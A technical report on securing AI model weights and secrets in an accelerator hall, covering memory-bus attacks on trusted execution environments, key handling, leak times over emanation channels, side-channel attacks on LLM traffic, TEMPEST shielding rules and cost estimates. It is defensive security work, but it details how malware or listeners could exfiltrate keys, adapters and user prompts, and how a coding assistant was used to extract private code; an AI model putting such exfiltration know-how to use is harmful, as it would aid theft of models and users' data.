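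*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The researchers also had to modify the server's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory channel they could observe. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of the attack as taking three minutes.

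The two listening attacks exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. If an address only ever contains "yes" or "no", an observer sees two ciphertexts and, after learning which is which, can read every later answer without breaking the cipher. Signing software processes secret numbers a few bits at a time, so a short list matching ciphertexts to values can be enough to recover a key.

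| Attack | Access needed | Systems | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Memory slot | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Brief access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Protected memory, including SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Memory slot and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Intel's certification key for the machine, and applications' own keys |

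The most serious loss was the certification key, which Intel uses to vouch for the keys that sign attestation documents. Chuang and colleagues took one from a machine with a fully up-to-date security status and could then produce valid-looking documents for unprotected software. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. In an accelerator hall, the same trick could cause the key service to send a data-encryption key to an unprotected machine.

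Better attestation would not have solved the whole problem. The researchers also took a private key directly from an application's TEE and used it to obtain the master key of Secret, a blockchain network. A checkpoint's data-encryption key would be a similar target while the CPU was using it.

#### How the vendors replied

The chipmakers did not dispute the results. Intel said that its memory encryption is not meant to stop WireTap or Battering RAM, and that it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. An integrity mode on its newer processors can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position on the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no planned mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

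A software update is unlikely to fix the memory encryption. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not change the encryption engine in current processors with such an update. The vendors' position is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider's guards, but for an SL5 operator it means that the memory encryption depends on the guards.

These attacks show where keys are in a server, but not that an antenna could pick them up from outside. An interposer touches the memory connections, while an antenna receives a mixture of signals from the whole board and every server around it. TEE.fail is therefore evidence of the need for tamper detection, supervised repairs and inspection of new servers, not for 100 dB of radio shielding around the hall.

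Operators can also limit how a stolen identity can be used. Chuang and colleagues suggest approving individual processors known to be in secure locations, and Intel says owners can use platform certificates to show which machines they control. The key service could therefore accept only chips on a list of the operator's own equipment. This would stop an impostor who uses a key from a server bought elsewhere, but not an impostor who uses a key from a server in the hall. The operator should remove a server from the list before it goes out for repair and put it back only after an inspection.

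### Which remedies work

Erasing the data-encryption key after loading helps against a passive listener, who then has fewer operations to record, but it does little against malware. A server reading 10 gigabytes per second takes a tenth of a second to decrypt a one-gigabyte piece, and a 5 kb/s channel can send the key in half that time. Malware could also save the key and send it later.

An operator who suspects that a key has leaked can re-encrypt the stored checkpoint with a new one. A server working at 2 gigabytes per second takes a little over eight minutes per terabyte. Re-encryption does not protect copies that a thief has already made, so operators should re-encrypt on a schedule instead of waiting for evidence of a theft, and treat each missing backup as permanently at risk.

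Decrypting only inside the accelerator would keep the key out of the CPU and the memory modules that the 2025 attacks targeted. The SL5 draft calls for this, along with a dedicated key store inside each accelerator and tamper protection that may erase sensitive data when someone opens the device. It also predicts that such hardware changes will take years, and lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. The change would expose the key in fewer places, but the key would still be in the hall, and the accelerator would still give off signals while using it.

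A checkpoint can be split into pieces, each encrypted with its own key. Large checkpoints usually need splitting because AES-GCM, a common encryption method, can handle at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that weights are large enough to exceed a cipher's safe limit for data under one key. Smaller pieces give a passive listener fewer operations to observe per key, but the time needed to leak all the keys rises only slowly.

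| Size of each piece | Keys for one terabyte | AES operations per key | Time to leak all the keys at 5 kb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 | 62.5 billion | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 | 62.5 million | 51 seconds |
| 1 megabyte | 1 million | 62,500 | 14 hours |
| 1 kilobyte | 1 billion | About 63 | 19 months |

One-megabyte pieces look practical. An HSM that unwrapped 1,000 keys per second would need about 17 minutes to release all the keys, compared with nearly 12 days for one-kilobyte pieces. The keys have to be independent random numbers, because if the hall computes them all from one master key, a thief needs only that key. Loading the same pieces repeatedly gives a listener more recordings to average, which removes some of the benefit.

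Separate keys are more useful for containing a break-in. If a model is spread over 16 servers, the key service can give each server only the keys for its own share. Malware on one server would then get a sixteenth of the model's keys, though it might get the rest by infecting the other servers.

#### A new key for every load

The strongest remedy for this design is to keep the storage keys out of the hall. There is already a reason to put a server that decrypts checkpoints in the shielded room. That server could decrypt the stored copy, re-encrypt it with a key made for a single load, and send the result to the hall over fiber. The accelerators would receive only the one-time key.

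A thief who captured the one-time key could decrypt only a recording of that load, not backups, stolen disks or intercepted drives. To make the recording, he would need a network tap running at the right moment, which is the hardest of the realistic ways to get the ciphertext. During training, the same approach works in reverse, with the hall encrypting each new checkpoint with a one-time key and the enclave re-encrypting it for storage.

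It also makes a forged attestation less useful to an attacker. If the enclave accepted the forgery, the attacker would receive a terabyte of weights and a one-time key that opens nothing else. The attacker would still have to get the weights out of the building, so the size argument would apply again.

This design adds a bottleneck and another machine that handles unencrypted weights. At 10 gigabytes per second, one server can prepare 864 one-terabyte loads a day if they are evenly spaced, but a hall that restarts after a power failure needs many at once. The operator could encrypt one copy for a group of machines, but they would then share a one-time key. The server should itself have a TEE, and it needs the enclave's physical protection because an interposer on the server would expose the storage keys.

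#### Control over the key service

Shielding does not protect the keys if someone can instruct the enclave to release them to the wrong machine. Changes to the key-release policy should therefore be possible only from a terminal inside the shielded room, with two people present. Administrators could then work in the hall without carrying credentials that control the keys.

The list of approved software needs the same care. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which a thief installs an old version of the TEE software that is still approved but has a known flaw, obtains the key through the normal process, and then exploits the flaw. The operator has to remove each version from the list when retiring it. Debug versions, which let a technician look inside the TEE, should never be on the list.

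For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until it is time to load weights in the hall. This suits a research model that starts once a week. For a training run that restarts after every hardware failure, the operator would have to either keep two people on call around the clock or leave the service connected. An operator who leaves it connected should at least log every key release and investigate any that doesn't match a planned load.

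## Other secrets small enough to leak from the hall

Besides keys, the hall holds other secrets small enough to leak through a slow channel. Malware on a server could send out the training code, the results of a safety test or the text a user has just typed. A passive listener could learn some facts about the model and how busy it is, but couldn't read the source code.

The table lists these secrets with the time each would take to leak at 5 kb/s. The sizes are illustrative assumptions, except the adapter's, which follows from the model's dimensions. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation.

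| Secret | Size | Time at 5 kb/s | What a thief gains | Could it move into the key enclave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and scale of a training run | 100 bytes | 0.2 seconds | Advance warning of a new model | No, the hall's power draw reveals it |
| Architecture and hyperparameters | 2 kilobytes | 3 seconds | A design to copy, and a start on recovering the weights | No, the chips have to carry out the design |
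| Evaluation results | 4 kilobytes | 6 seconds | Knowledge of what the model can do and where it fails | Yes, if the scoring happens there |
| System prompt | 18 kilobytes | 29 seconds | The operator's instructions | No, the model has to read it |
| Training recipe | 20 kilobytes | 32 seconds | A cheaper way to train a similar model | Only in part |
| A long conversation with a user | 30 kilobytes | 48 seconds | Whatever the user confided | No, it arises in the hall |
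| Training code | 10 megabytes | 4.4 hours | A working training system | Only for storage |
| Adapter | 66 megabytes | 29 hours | A specialized model, if he has the base model | Only for storage |

### Training code and recipes

RAND's report on algorithmic insights defines them as the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and sorts them into three groups. Pretraining and training-time insights include new architectures, training algorithms and ways to clean data. Post-training insights improve a finished base model, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. Inference and deployment insights make a model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it.

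A stolen pretraining recipe is useful only to thieves who have the computing power, data and engineers to train a large model, or who can sell it to someone who does. But a small team could apply many stolen post-training and inference techniques to models that anyone can download.

According to RAND, insights are harder to contain than weights because they exist in so many places. An operator can confine weights to guarded servers, but the same training recipe may be in code on a laptop, an internal document, a chat message and its developers' memories. Insights are also too small to have what the report calls a "size defense". For example, the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

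Good training methods can be worth a great deal of money. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a developer 16 months behind the leader needs four times as much computing, so stealing the leader's methods could cut the cost of a $400 million training run to $100 million. The thief could also use the methods to train later models, while stolen weights would provide only one model.

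A 10-megabyte archive of training code (80 million bits) would take about 4.4 hours to leak at 5 kb/s. The archive could well be smaller. RAND describes a large training pipeline as tens of thousands of lines of code, and 50,000 lines of 40 characters come to only 2 megabytes, which would leak in 53 minutes. Xiao and colleagues got a magnetic signal out of a metal enclosure at 41 b/s after error correction. Even at that rate, the 10-megabyte archive would leak in about 23 days, though the receiver would have to stay close to the infected computer.

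Storing the code in the key enclave would help as little as storing encrypted checkpoints there, because the code is exposed when programmers open it on their workstations and when the hall runs it. RAND suggests that systems assemble the sensitive components only when a job needs them and remove them afterward. This suits a job that lasts an hour, but a training run can last months, and the assembled code has to stay available throughout.

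The operator can at least limit what goes into the hall. The servers need the program and its settings, but not the programmers' comments, the design documents or the records of failed experiments. Leaving out the records of failures is worthwhile because, as RAND notes, knowing what does not work is part of an insight's value.

Coding assistants can undo this separation. If engineers write training code with help from a model running in the hall, the code and its comments enter the hall in prompts. At the fourth of its five security levels for insights, RAND rules out assistants that send code to outside companies, which leaves assistants that run on the operator's own accelerators.

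### Adapters

LoRA, a widely used method for making adapters, adds a small correction to some of a model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices:

*W′ = W + AB*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the adapter's rank. The adapter therefore contains *r × (d + k)* numbers, while *W* contains *d × k*.

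Suppose a developer makes a rank-16 adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers. In each layer, it adjusts the query matrix, which is 8,192 by 8,192, and the value matrix, which is 8,192 by 1,024.

- **Query matrix:** 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 parameters
- **Value matrix:** 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 147,456 parameters
- **All 80 layers:** 80 × (262,144 + 147,456) = 32,768,000 parameters

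At 16 bits each, these 33 million parameters come to 524 million bits, which take about 29 hours to leak at 5 kb/s. The whole model, at 8 bits per weight, would take 3.5 years.

A thief may not need all 16 bits of each parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how much random data models can store, and reports 3.95 bits per parameter for full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. If an adapter held a similar amount and a thief could compress it that far, the transfer would take about 7 hours. This is only a hint, because a thief who knew how much information an adapter holds would still need a way to compress it.

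Small adapters can also reproduce the effect of much more extensive training. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that rank-32 adapters trained on just 100 problems brought the original models to the same accuracy on two math tests as versions trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. The adapters had less than half a percent as many parameters as the models. An adapter of this design for the 70-billion-parameter model would have about 131 million parameters, assuming the key and value matrices are the same size, and would take nearly five days to leak.

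Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters far smaller still. One of them, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 13 parameters of 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, less than a 256-bit key. With it, the model scored 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. It is unclear how much the adapter contributed, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 percent in one place and as 88.2 percent in a table that takes its baseline from another study. The results on harder problems are more persuasive. Averaged over six math tests, an adapter with 196 parameters gave the model 87 percent of the improvement from full training.

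Such a small number of parameters may be enough because reinforcement learning provides so little information. Each attempt at a problem is marked right or wrong, which gives at most one bit. Morris and colleagues used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits in total. Training on worked solutions required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. An adapter that teaches a model new facts would presumably have to be larger too.

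An adapter does nothing without its base model, but many developers start from a base model that anyone can download. As Horvath and colleagues point out, a thief then has to extract only the adapter. A company that keeps its base model secret is better off, because the base is too large to extract through emanations. But if the base model ever leaks, the thief can take each later adapter in a day or so.

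A passive listener would still struggle to recover the 33 million parameters. BarraCUDA required six minutes of calculation per weight. At that rate, one machine would need about 370 years, and a thousand machines would need four and a half months. The parameters are also spread over 80 layers, far more than in any network from which researchers have recovered weights this way.

Merging the adapter into the weights inside the shielded room and sending only the merged model to the hall would not stop malware from leaking the adapter. A rank-16 correction can be fully reconstructed from 16 independent rows and 16 independent columns, so the malware could send just those rows and columns of each merged matrix. A thief with the base model could then subtract the original values and rebuild the adapter. This would take about as much data as leaking the adapter itself, although rounding in the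 merged weights would introduce errors.

### Prompts, answers and test results

Users' prompts arrive encrypted, but the accelerators have to process them in plaintext. A 5 kb/s channel carries about 100 words per second, or 9 million a day. This is far too little to copy all of a popular service's traffic, but malware could search for particular names or subjects and send only those conversations. Most conversations with a public chatbot would not interest a foreign intelligence service, but those from a defense ministry or the developer's own researchers probably would, so the risk depends on who uses the service.

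Someone who can watch the network can learn a little about users' conversations with language models without going near the hall. Encryption hides the words, but the size and timing of the packets still vary with the text. *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, a February 2026 post on Schneier's blog, collects three papers on this encrypted traffic. One of them, *Whisper Leak*, tested an attack on 28 models. For many of the models, the attack picked out conversations on a sensitive topic such as money laundering with no false alarms, but it caught only 5 to 20 percent of them.

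Another of the papers concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking the guesses. The pattern of right and wrong guesses affects the packets. When the model's answers varied little, the researchers could use this pattern to tell which of 50 known prompts a user had sent more than 75 percent of the time. They also extracted text from a confidential data store at more than 25 tokens per second. Padding the packets makes these attacks harder, but shielding the hall has no effect because the packets leave through the network.

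System prompts are rarely worth shielding. Some developers publish theirs, and a customer can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions. If an operator has put a password or an unpublished technique in a system prompt, removing it is a better remedy than shielding.

Evaluation results are the easiest of these secrets to leak. Whether a model passed a test for dangerous capabilities may be a single bit, so no limit on the leak rate can protect it. To keep the results out of the hall, operators can send the model's responses over fiber to a shielded room, where another computer compares them with the correct answers. Malware in the hall would then have to leak the responses themselves for the thief to grade. Ten thousand responses of 500 words each would take about 13 hours at 5 kb/s, compared with 6 seconds for the scores. The scoring computer should have its own shielded room if possible,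 because evaluation staff would otherwise be entering and leaving the room that holds the HSMs.

### The timing and scale of training runs

Even full shielding would not hide a large training run, because the hall's power consumption could still be measured on the supply line outside. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts, a hall that draws 30 megawatts is running about 20,000 chips. Someone who measures the power on that line for three months can estimate how much computing went into the model and when the run ended.

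The operator could hide the pattern by filling idle capacity with meaningless work, so that the hall is always fully loaded. For a 30-megawatt hall, that could cost up to $1,800 an hour at $60 per megawatt-hour. Accepting the leak would probably make more sense.

### Easier ways to steal the same secrets

A defender could argue that shielding the hall to protect these secrets would waste money, since hardly anyone needs an antenna to steal them. RAND's evidence mostly supports this. The report draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, who consistently ranked human intelligence, such as recruiting employees or drawing them out in conversation, as the most serious threat. They also judged that even amateurs could carry out several simple attacks, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems.

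RAND gives examples of how little effort such thefts can take. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers succeeded in 91 percent of their attempts to capture sensitive information just by looking at it, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, to extract source code from private repositories.

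The benefit of shielding depends on how well the operator has closed these other routes. Suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of getting a training recipe through emanations and an independent 30 percent chance of getting it some other way. Perfect shielding would reduce the total risk only from 31.4 to 30 percent. If the operator had already reduced the other risks to 1 percent, the same shielding would reduce the total from about 3 to 1 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why shielding should come late in a security program.

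The reply is much weaker for an isolated site. RAND's highest security level would ban remote work on insights, restrict travel and perhaps have staff live on the premises. The most sensitive projects would have separate staff and no network connection to one another. These measures leave a spy few easy ways to steal a recipe, so emanations become a larger share of the remaining risk.

Separating the teams also makes the hall a better target. If each team knows only its own part of the training recipe, a spy who recruits one researcher gets only that part. But a training run combines the architecture, data and settings in the hall, so malware there could collect a complete recipe that no single employee knows.

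Prompts are another exception. An employee can describe a training method from memory but can't repeat what thousands of customers typed. Watching the network usually reveals only the subject of a conversation, so malware in the hall may be one of the few ways to get the full text.

Some of the experts in RAND's study who came from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielding was necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered it essential against states. Only one of the 20 experts listed radio attacks as an area of expertise, so the study is better evidence of how easily people leak secrets than of how well an antenna would work. The study's list of systems that might need shielding at the fourth level includes training clusters as well as key servers, which does not fit a design that fully shields only the keys.

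Fully shielding the hall would protect the code and adapters more than the keys. In the earlier example of a strong transmitter with a 100 kHz band, the 10-megabyte archive would leak through 60 dB of attenuation in about 15 hours and the adapter in about 4 days. At 100 dB, the archive would take about 18 years and the adapter about 115 years, but a key would still take only half an hour and a 20-kilobyte recipe 13 days. The operator would therefore still have to keep malware out of the hall.

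## How much protection to give the hall: rules, options and costs

Even if an operator keeps every long-lived key in a shielded room, one-time keys, adapters, training code and users' conversations still pass through the hall. US government practice is a sensible starting point for deciding how much to spend on protecting them, because the government has rationed TEMPEST measures for decades.

### Red, black and inspectable space

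Government installers call equipment red if it handles unencrypted secrets and black if it handles only encrypted or unclassified data. NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from a US government security committee, recommends keeping the two apart so that black cables don't carry red signals out of the building. For equipment that radiates very little, a gap of 50 centimeters is enough. In an AI data center, the accelerators would be red, and the pump controllers, power meters and badge readers would be black. Some of this black equipment probably reports to outside companies, so keeping it away from the servers is a cheap first step.

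The other measures depend largely on the inspectable space. This is the space around the equipment where a spy could not practically listen, or where the owner has legal authority to find and remove him. NSTISSC compares the distance to the edge of this space with how strongly the equipment radiates.

| Equipment | Less than 20 m of inspectable space | 20 to 100 m | More than 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
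| Meets the strictest limits | Acceptable with separation | Acceptable with separation | Acceptable with separation |
| Meets the middle limits | May be hazardous | Acceptable with separation | Acceptable with separation |
| Meets the loosest limits, or has no rating | May be hazardous | May be hazardous | Acceptable with separation |

Ordinary servers have no TEMPEST rating, so they belong in the bottom row. An operator following the table would want more than 100 meters of controlled ground on every side. For a hall 100 meters by 50, that means a plot of about 300 by 250 meters, or 7.5 hectares. A plot that size is realistic in the countryside but not in most cities.

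The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), a manual for applying such rules, explains how to draw the boundary. The reviewer imagines managing a spy operation with one highly trained technician and a set of expensive receivers, and considers where it would be worth risking the technician. On a foreign base, land counts as inspectable only if American staff can enter it with no more than an hour's notice. An AI company that rents part of a building could apply the same test to the rooms next door, above and below.

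The manual also discourages unnecessary spending. Reviewers look for a reason not to apply each measure on the required list, and plans that cost more than $1,000 usually need advance approval from a central specialist. Both documents are old, and newer guidance may have replaced parts of them. But they show that it is normal to protect some equipment less than other equipment, even for classified information.

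### What distance can replace

Gabrielson, in *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities*, a guide for security engineers, gives a formula for the share of a transmitter's power that reaches a receiver in open space:

*P₂ / P₁ = (3λ / 8πd)²*

*P₁* is the transmitted power, *P₂* the received power, *λ* the wavelength and *d* the distance, which has to be much larger than the wavelength. When an eavesdropper moves from distance *d₁* to *d₂*, everything except the distance cancels out:

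*extra attenuation in dB = 20 × log₁₀(d₂ / d₁)*

Each tenfold increase in distance therefore adds 20 dB.

| Distance | Attenuation compared with 1 m |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 20 dB |
| 20 m | 26 dB |
| 100 m | 40 dB |
| 1 km | 60 dB |
| 100 km | 100 dB |

Distance alone can't realistically match a 100 dB enclosure, because the receiver would have to be 100 kilometers away, but distance can add to the protection of a weaker shield. The U.S. Air Force standard for shielded rooms and buildings is 50 dB, plus 10 dB to allow for aging. A new shield built to this standard and 100 meters of guarded ground around it together weaken a radio signal as much as a 100 dB shield with a receiver 1 meter outside.

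A hall could reach 60 dB of shielding without a steel box. Gabrielson lists 72 dB at 1 GHz for a room lined with metal foil, which builders can apply to existing walls. Holes wider than 10 to 15 millimeters spoil the shielding. Even steel rooms loosen with age, and poorly sealed joints reduce their shielding by about 30 dB.

Distance works especially well against low-frequency magnetic fields, which metal barely stops. Moving the receiver from 1 meter to 100 meters away weakens the field of a small coil by 120 dB, compared with 40 dB for radio waves. The GPU signal that Xiao and colleagues got out of a Faraday cage would be practically impossible to receive from outside a large site. Distance helps much less with signals that travel along power lines and pipes.

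Ordinary building walls are a poor substitute for either distance or shielding. The Air Force manual credits 6 inches of reinforced concrete with 20 dB, but an 8-inch reinforced concrete wall with only about 12. According to Gabrielson, a grid of reinforcing bars weakens radio waves only below a cutoff frequency:

*f = c / 2s*

Here *c* is the speed of light and *s* is the spacing of the bars. If the bars are 20 centimeters apart, the cutoff is 750 MHz. The grid provides 20 dB of shielding at 75 MHz but none at 800 MHz, the frequency Zhan and colleagues' malware used to transmit through a concrete wall.

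Measuring a building's attenuation is safer than assuming a value. NSTISSC describes a method in which testers send signals between 10 and 1,000 MHz through the structure and compare the results with a reference measurement over 20 meters of open field. An operator could do this before buying any shielding, and then put the servers that emit stronger signals in the parts of the hall with the most attenuation.

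### Government rules that do not fit the proposal

Government practice supports selective protection, but the U.S. Air Force instructs installers in its manual not to put cryptographic equipment in a shielded enclosure, which is where the proposal puts the HSMs. A likely reason is that military cipher machines take in plaintext (red) and send out ciphertext (black), and a metal wire carrying the ciphertext through the shield could carry other signals with it. An HSM that communicates over fiber avoids this problem, but an operator still can't cite the manual as a precedent for the key enclave.

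The rules also treat size differently from the proposal, which leaves the hall without full shielding partly because it is so large. Both government documents recommend considering a shield around the whole facility when a system is so large and complex that treating each piece of equipment would be impossible or exorbitantly expensive. NSTISSC adds that planners should first compare the cost with the alternatives.

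A hall with thousands of servers fits that description well. Buying TEMPEST-certified equipment instead would be a poor choice for an AI company. The Air Force estimates that such equipment costs about ten times as much to maintain as ordinary equipment, and any modification voids the certification.

By contrast, the rules for power lines are lenient for large facilities. According to NSTISSC, a facility doesn't need to filter its AC power if it draws an average of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes (roughly 100 kilowatts) and its transformer is inside the inspectable space. A 30-megawatt hall draws about 300 times that minimum. Gabrielson reports that government auditors went further and rejected filters for any US facility in a controlled area, however vulnerable it was.

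The exemption presumably assumes that in a large facility, many machines drown out the signal from any one of them. That is reasonable if an attacker only listens, but malware could make thousands of chips switch between working and idling in unison. The more chips it controlled, the stronger the signal on the power line would be. Filters would not stop the signal if the pattern were very slow. Solid-state backup power supplies may help against faster signals, because converting AC to DC and back in theory isolates the supply line from them.

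### What the SL5 draft requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026) puts the strongest shielding around the weights, whereas the proposal puts it around the keys. The standard requires the whole protected network, including remote offices where staff use it, to be inside Red Zones, secure areas that follow the construction rules of US intelligence agencies. Every Red Zone needs radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning. Systems that process the protected models also need shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, the specification for 100 dB rooms.

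The draft's construction rules depend on whether the operator mainly wants to prevent the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage, dangerous behavior by the AI itself and the theft of algorithms. An operator with the narrower aim might be able to argue for protecting the hall less than the key-management rooms. But the draft's list of critical assets also includes the models' outputs, and research and software that would help an adversary develop similar models. These are the small secrets that remain in the hall, so it would be hard to leave them out and still claim SL5.

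The draft leaves several decisions about emanations open.

| Open question | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| TEMPEST zone class of Red Zones | How much controlled ground a hall needs |
| Full NSA 94-106 for racks, or a reduced version | The cost of each rack, and how easily air can pass through it |
| Isolation of the weights by rack, room or building | Whether operators shield racks or the whole hall |
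| Shared power, cooling and fire suppression | Whether pipes and cables could carry signals between protected areas |
| Certification by the company itself | Whether outsiders can trust the result |

Self-certification matters because the rules leave so much to judgment. In government, a certified specialist employed by the state decides which measures a site needs. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, and so would decide whether their own employer should pay for a shield.

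The draft's main TEMPEST reference is NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, which it cites for the measures in Red Zones. This is a laboratory test standard for equipment, and NSTISSC lists it as classified, so a private company can't check its equipment against the full limits without government help. A later version could make compliance easier by citing installation guidance that companies can read and stating how many decibels of shielding the walls and racks need to provide.

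### MIRI's light enclosures

A three-week MIRI study covers how to stop a data center's owner from hiding computation that an international agreement bans. It includes a much cheaper design, which is meant to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second without a full TEMPEST enclosure.

MIRI applies the design to groups of eight racks:

- **Steel sheets** cover at least five sides of the group, and more sheets separate the racks. Cables, air and water enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends.
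- **Radio noise** from transmitters inside the enclosure drowns out hidden signals. Antennas behind these transmitters listen for anything suspicious. They can ignore the noise because the defender knows its pattern. Ordinary radios have suppressed their own noise by 39 dB in this way.
- **Power filters** remove fast signals from the cables, and added noise covers the slower ones. MIRI expects this to reduce the leak to tens of bits per second per cable.
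- **Breaks in the structure** stop vibrations and stray currents. The racks stand apart on soft mounts, and the cooling water falls through the air in a plastic tank, so the water column can't carry sound out.
- **Unannounced inspections** look for hidden hardware, and inspectors take some equipment apart.

The metal is the easy part of shielding. At 800 MHz, a radio wave fades substantially within about 1/140 of a millimeter of steel, so almost nothing gets through a solid one-millimeter sheet. MIRI estimates that the raw steel for a group of eight racks costs $310 to $445. Even a hall with 13,000 square meters of surface would need only about 100 tonnes of this sheet, which would cost less than $90,000 at MIRI's prices.

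The openings are harder to seal. By Gabrielson's formula, a hole 1 centimeter across attenuates an 800 MHz signal by about 25 dB, while a gap 19 centimeters long does not attenuate it at all. The design therefore needs ducts with bends, and a cheap enclosure can fail at a badly fitted cover.

MIRI calculates that limiting a radio band 1 GHz wide to 1 kb/s requires a signal 62 dB weaker than the noise. Its formula adds the benefit of the shield to that of the noise, which works for a receiver in a neighboring rack that has its own noise source. But for a receiver outside the enclosure, the shield weakens the noise as much as the signal, so the two benefits don't simply add. An operator worried about a distant receiver should rely mainly on shielding and distance. Deliberate jamming may also be illegal, an issue MIRI leaves aside.

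#### What it costs, and why it does not protect keys

MIRI estimates that the parts to protect each group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the hardware cost if a rack costs $4 million. Power filters are probably the largest expense. They were hard to price because manufacturers mostly build them to order. MIRI's estimate assumes mass production for data centers around the world and excludes guards and inspections. Destroying ten racks to search for hidden transmitters would cost $40 million.

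The design relies on cheaters fearing they will be caught. An owner who breaks an agreement loses if inspectors find one hidden transmitter, so each added sensor makes cheating less attractive. But a company protecting its keys loses as soon as one key gets out.

Random inspections also work less well for such a company. If a share *p* of the racks contains a hidden transmitter, the chance that inspectors find at least one after opening *n* racks is:

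*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If one rack in ten has a transmitter, opening ten racks at random finds at least one about 65 percent of the time. An owner running a large secret computation might need that many transmitters, but a spy needs only one, and ten random inspections in a hall with 278 racks would find it less than 4 percent of the time.

At the 5 kb/s that MIRI tolerates, a 256-bit key leaks in well under a second. Tightening the limit would not solve this, because the operator would have to reduce the total rate to about 0.000008 b/s to make the key take a year to leak.

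### Four options for the same hall

The example is a 30-megawatt hall, 100 meters long, 50 wide and 10 high, with about 20,000 accelerators. They fill 278 racks of 72 each, or about 35 of MIRI's groups. At $4 million per rack, the hardware costs $1.1 billion.

Shielded rooms are custom projects without a standard price, so the estimates below use illustrative prices of $2,000 per square meter of installed 100 dB shielding for rooms and $6,000 for racks. The rack price is higher because almost every panel is a door or has an opening. Each rack is 0.6 meters wide, 1.2 deep and 2.3 high. For the two options that need power filters for the whole hall, the estimates use MIRI's highest figure, $150,000 per group, as a stand-in for the cost of the filters alone.

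| Option | What the operator builds | Estimated cost | Share of hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hall | 13,000 m² of shielding and filters for 30 MW | $31 million | 2.8% |
| Shielded racks | 2,700 m² of shielding on 278 racks, and the same filters | $21 million | 1.9% |
| Light enclosures | 35 groups with MIRI's parts | $1.2 million to $5.3 million | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Key enclave only | One room with 110 m² of shielding and filters for 10 kW | About $220,000 | 0.02% |

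The first three figures cover only the hall, so an operator who also wants a key enclave has to add its cost. None includes land, guards, cooling redesign or construction delays.

The ratios are more reliable than the totals because they don't depend on the assumed price per square meter. The hall has about 118 times as much surface to shield as the key enclave, and its filters have to carry 3,000 times as much power, so shielding only the enclave is much cheaper. But shielding the hall may be more affordable than its size suggests, because the accelerators are so expensive. The shield would have to cost about $8,000 per square meter, four times the assumed price, before the whole-hall option reached a tenth of the hardware cost.

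#### Cooling

If air removed all 30 megawatts of heat and warmed by 10 degrees Celsius, fans would have to move about 2,500 cubic meters of air per second. At an air speed of 3 meters per second, this would require 830 square meters of metal honeycomb for the incoming air and the same area for the outgoing air, which together would make up about an eighth of the shield.

Water cooling makes full shielding far more practical. The same heat would warm about 0.7 cubic meters of water per second by 10 degrees. At 2 meters per second, the supply pipes would need a combined cross-section of only 0.36 square meters, and so would the return pipes. Each pipe would still need careful treatment where it passes through the shield.

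Shielded racks are harder to design because power, water, air and fiber must enter each one. If water removed 90 percent of a rack's heat, air would still have to remove about 11 kilowatts. That would take about 0.3 square meters of honeycomb for intake and the same for exhaust, which would fit on the front and back doors. MIRI chose light enclosures partly because it expected the airflow, thick power cables and many optical links of AI racks to make 100 dB of shielding difficult to achieve.

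#### Testing and repairs

A shield must be inspected and retested for as long as the hall operates. The U.S. Air Force requires annual inspections for rust, cracks and loose bolts, and a new attenuation test every three years. Under the National Security Agency's test procedure, the hall has about 780 test points and the key room has 7. The lowest reading determines the result, so one damaged door seal could make the hall fail even if the other 779 points pass.

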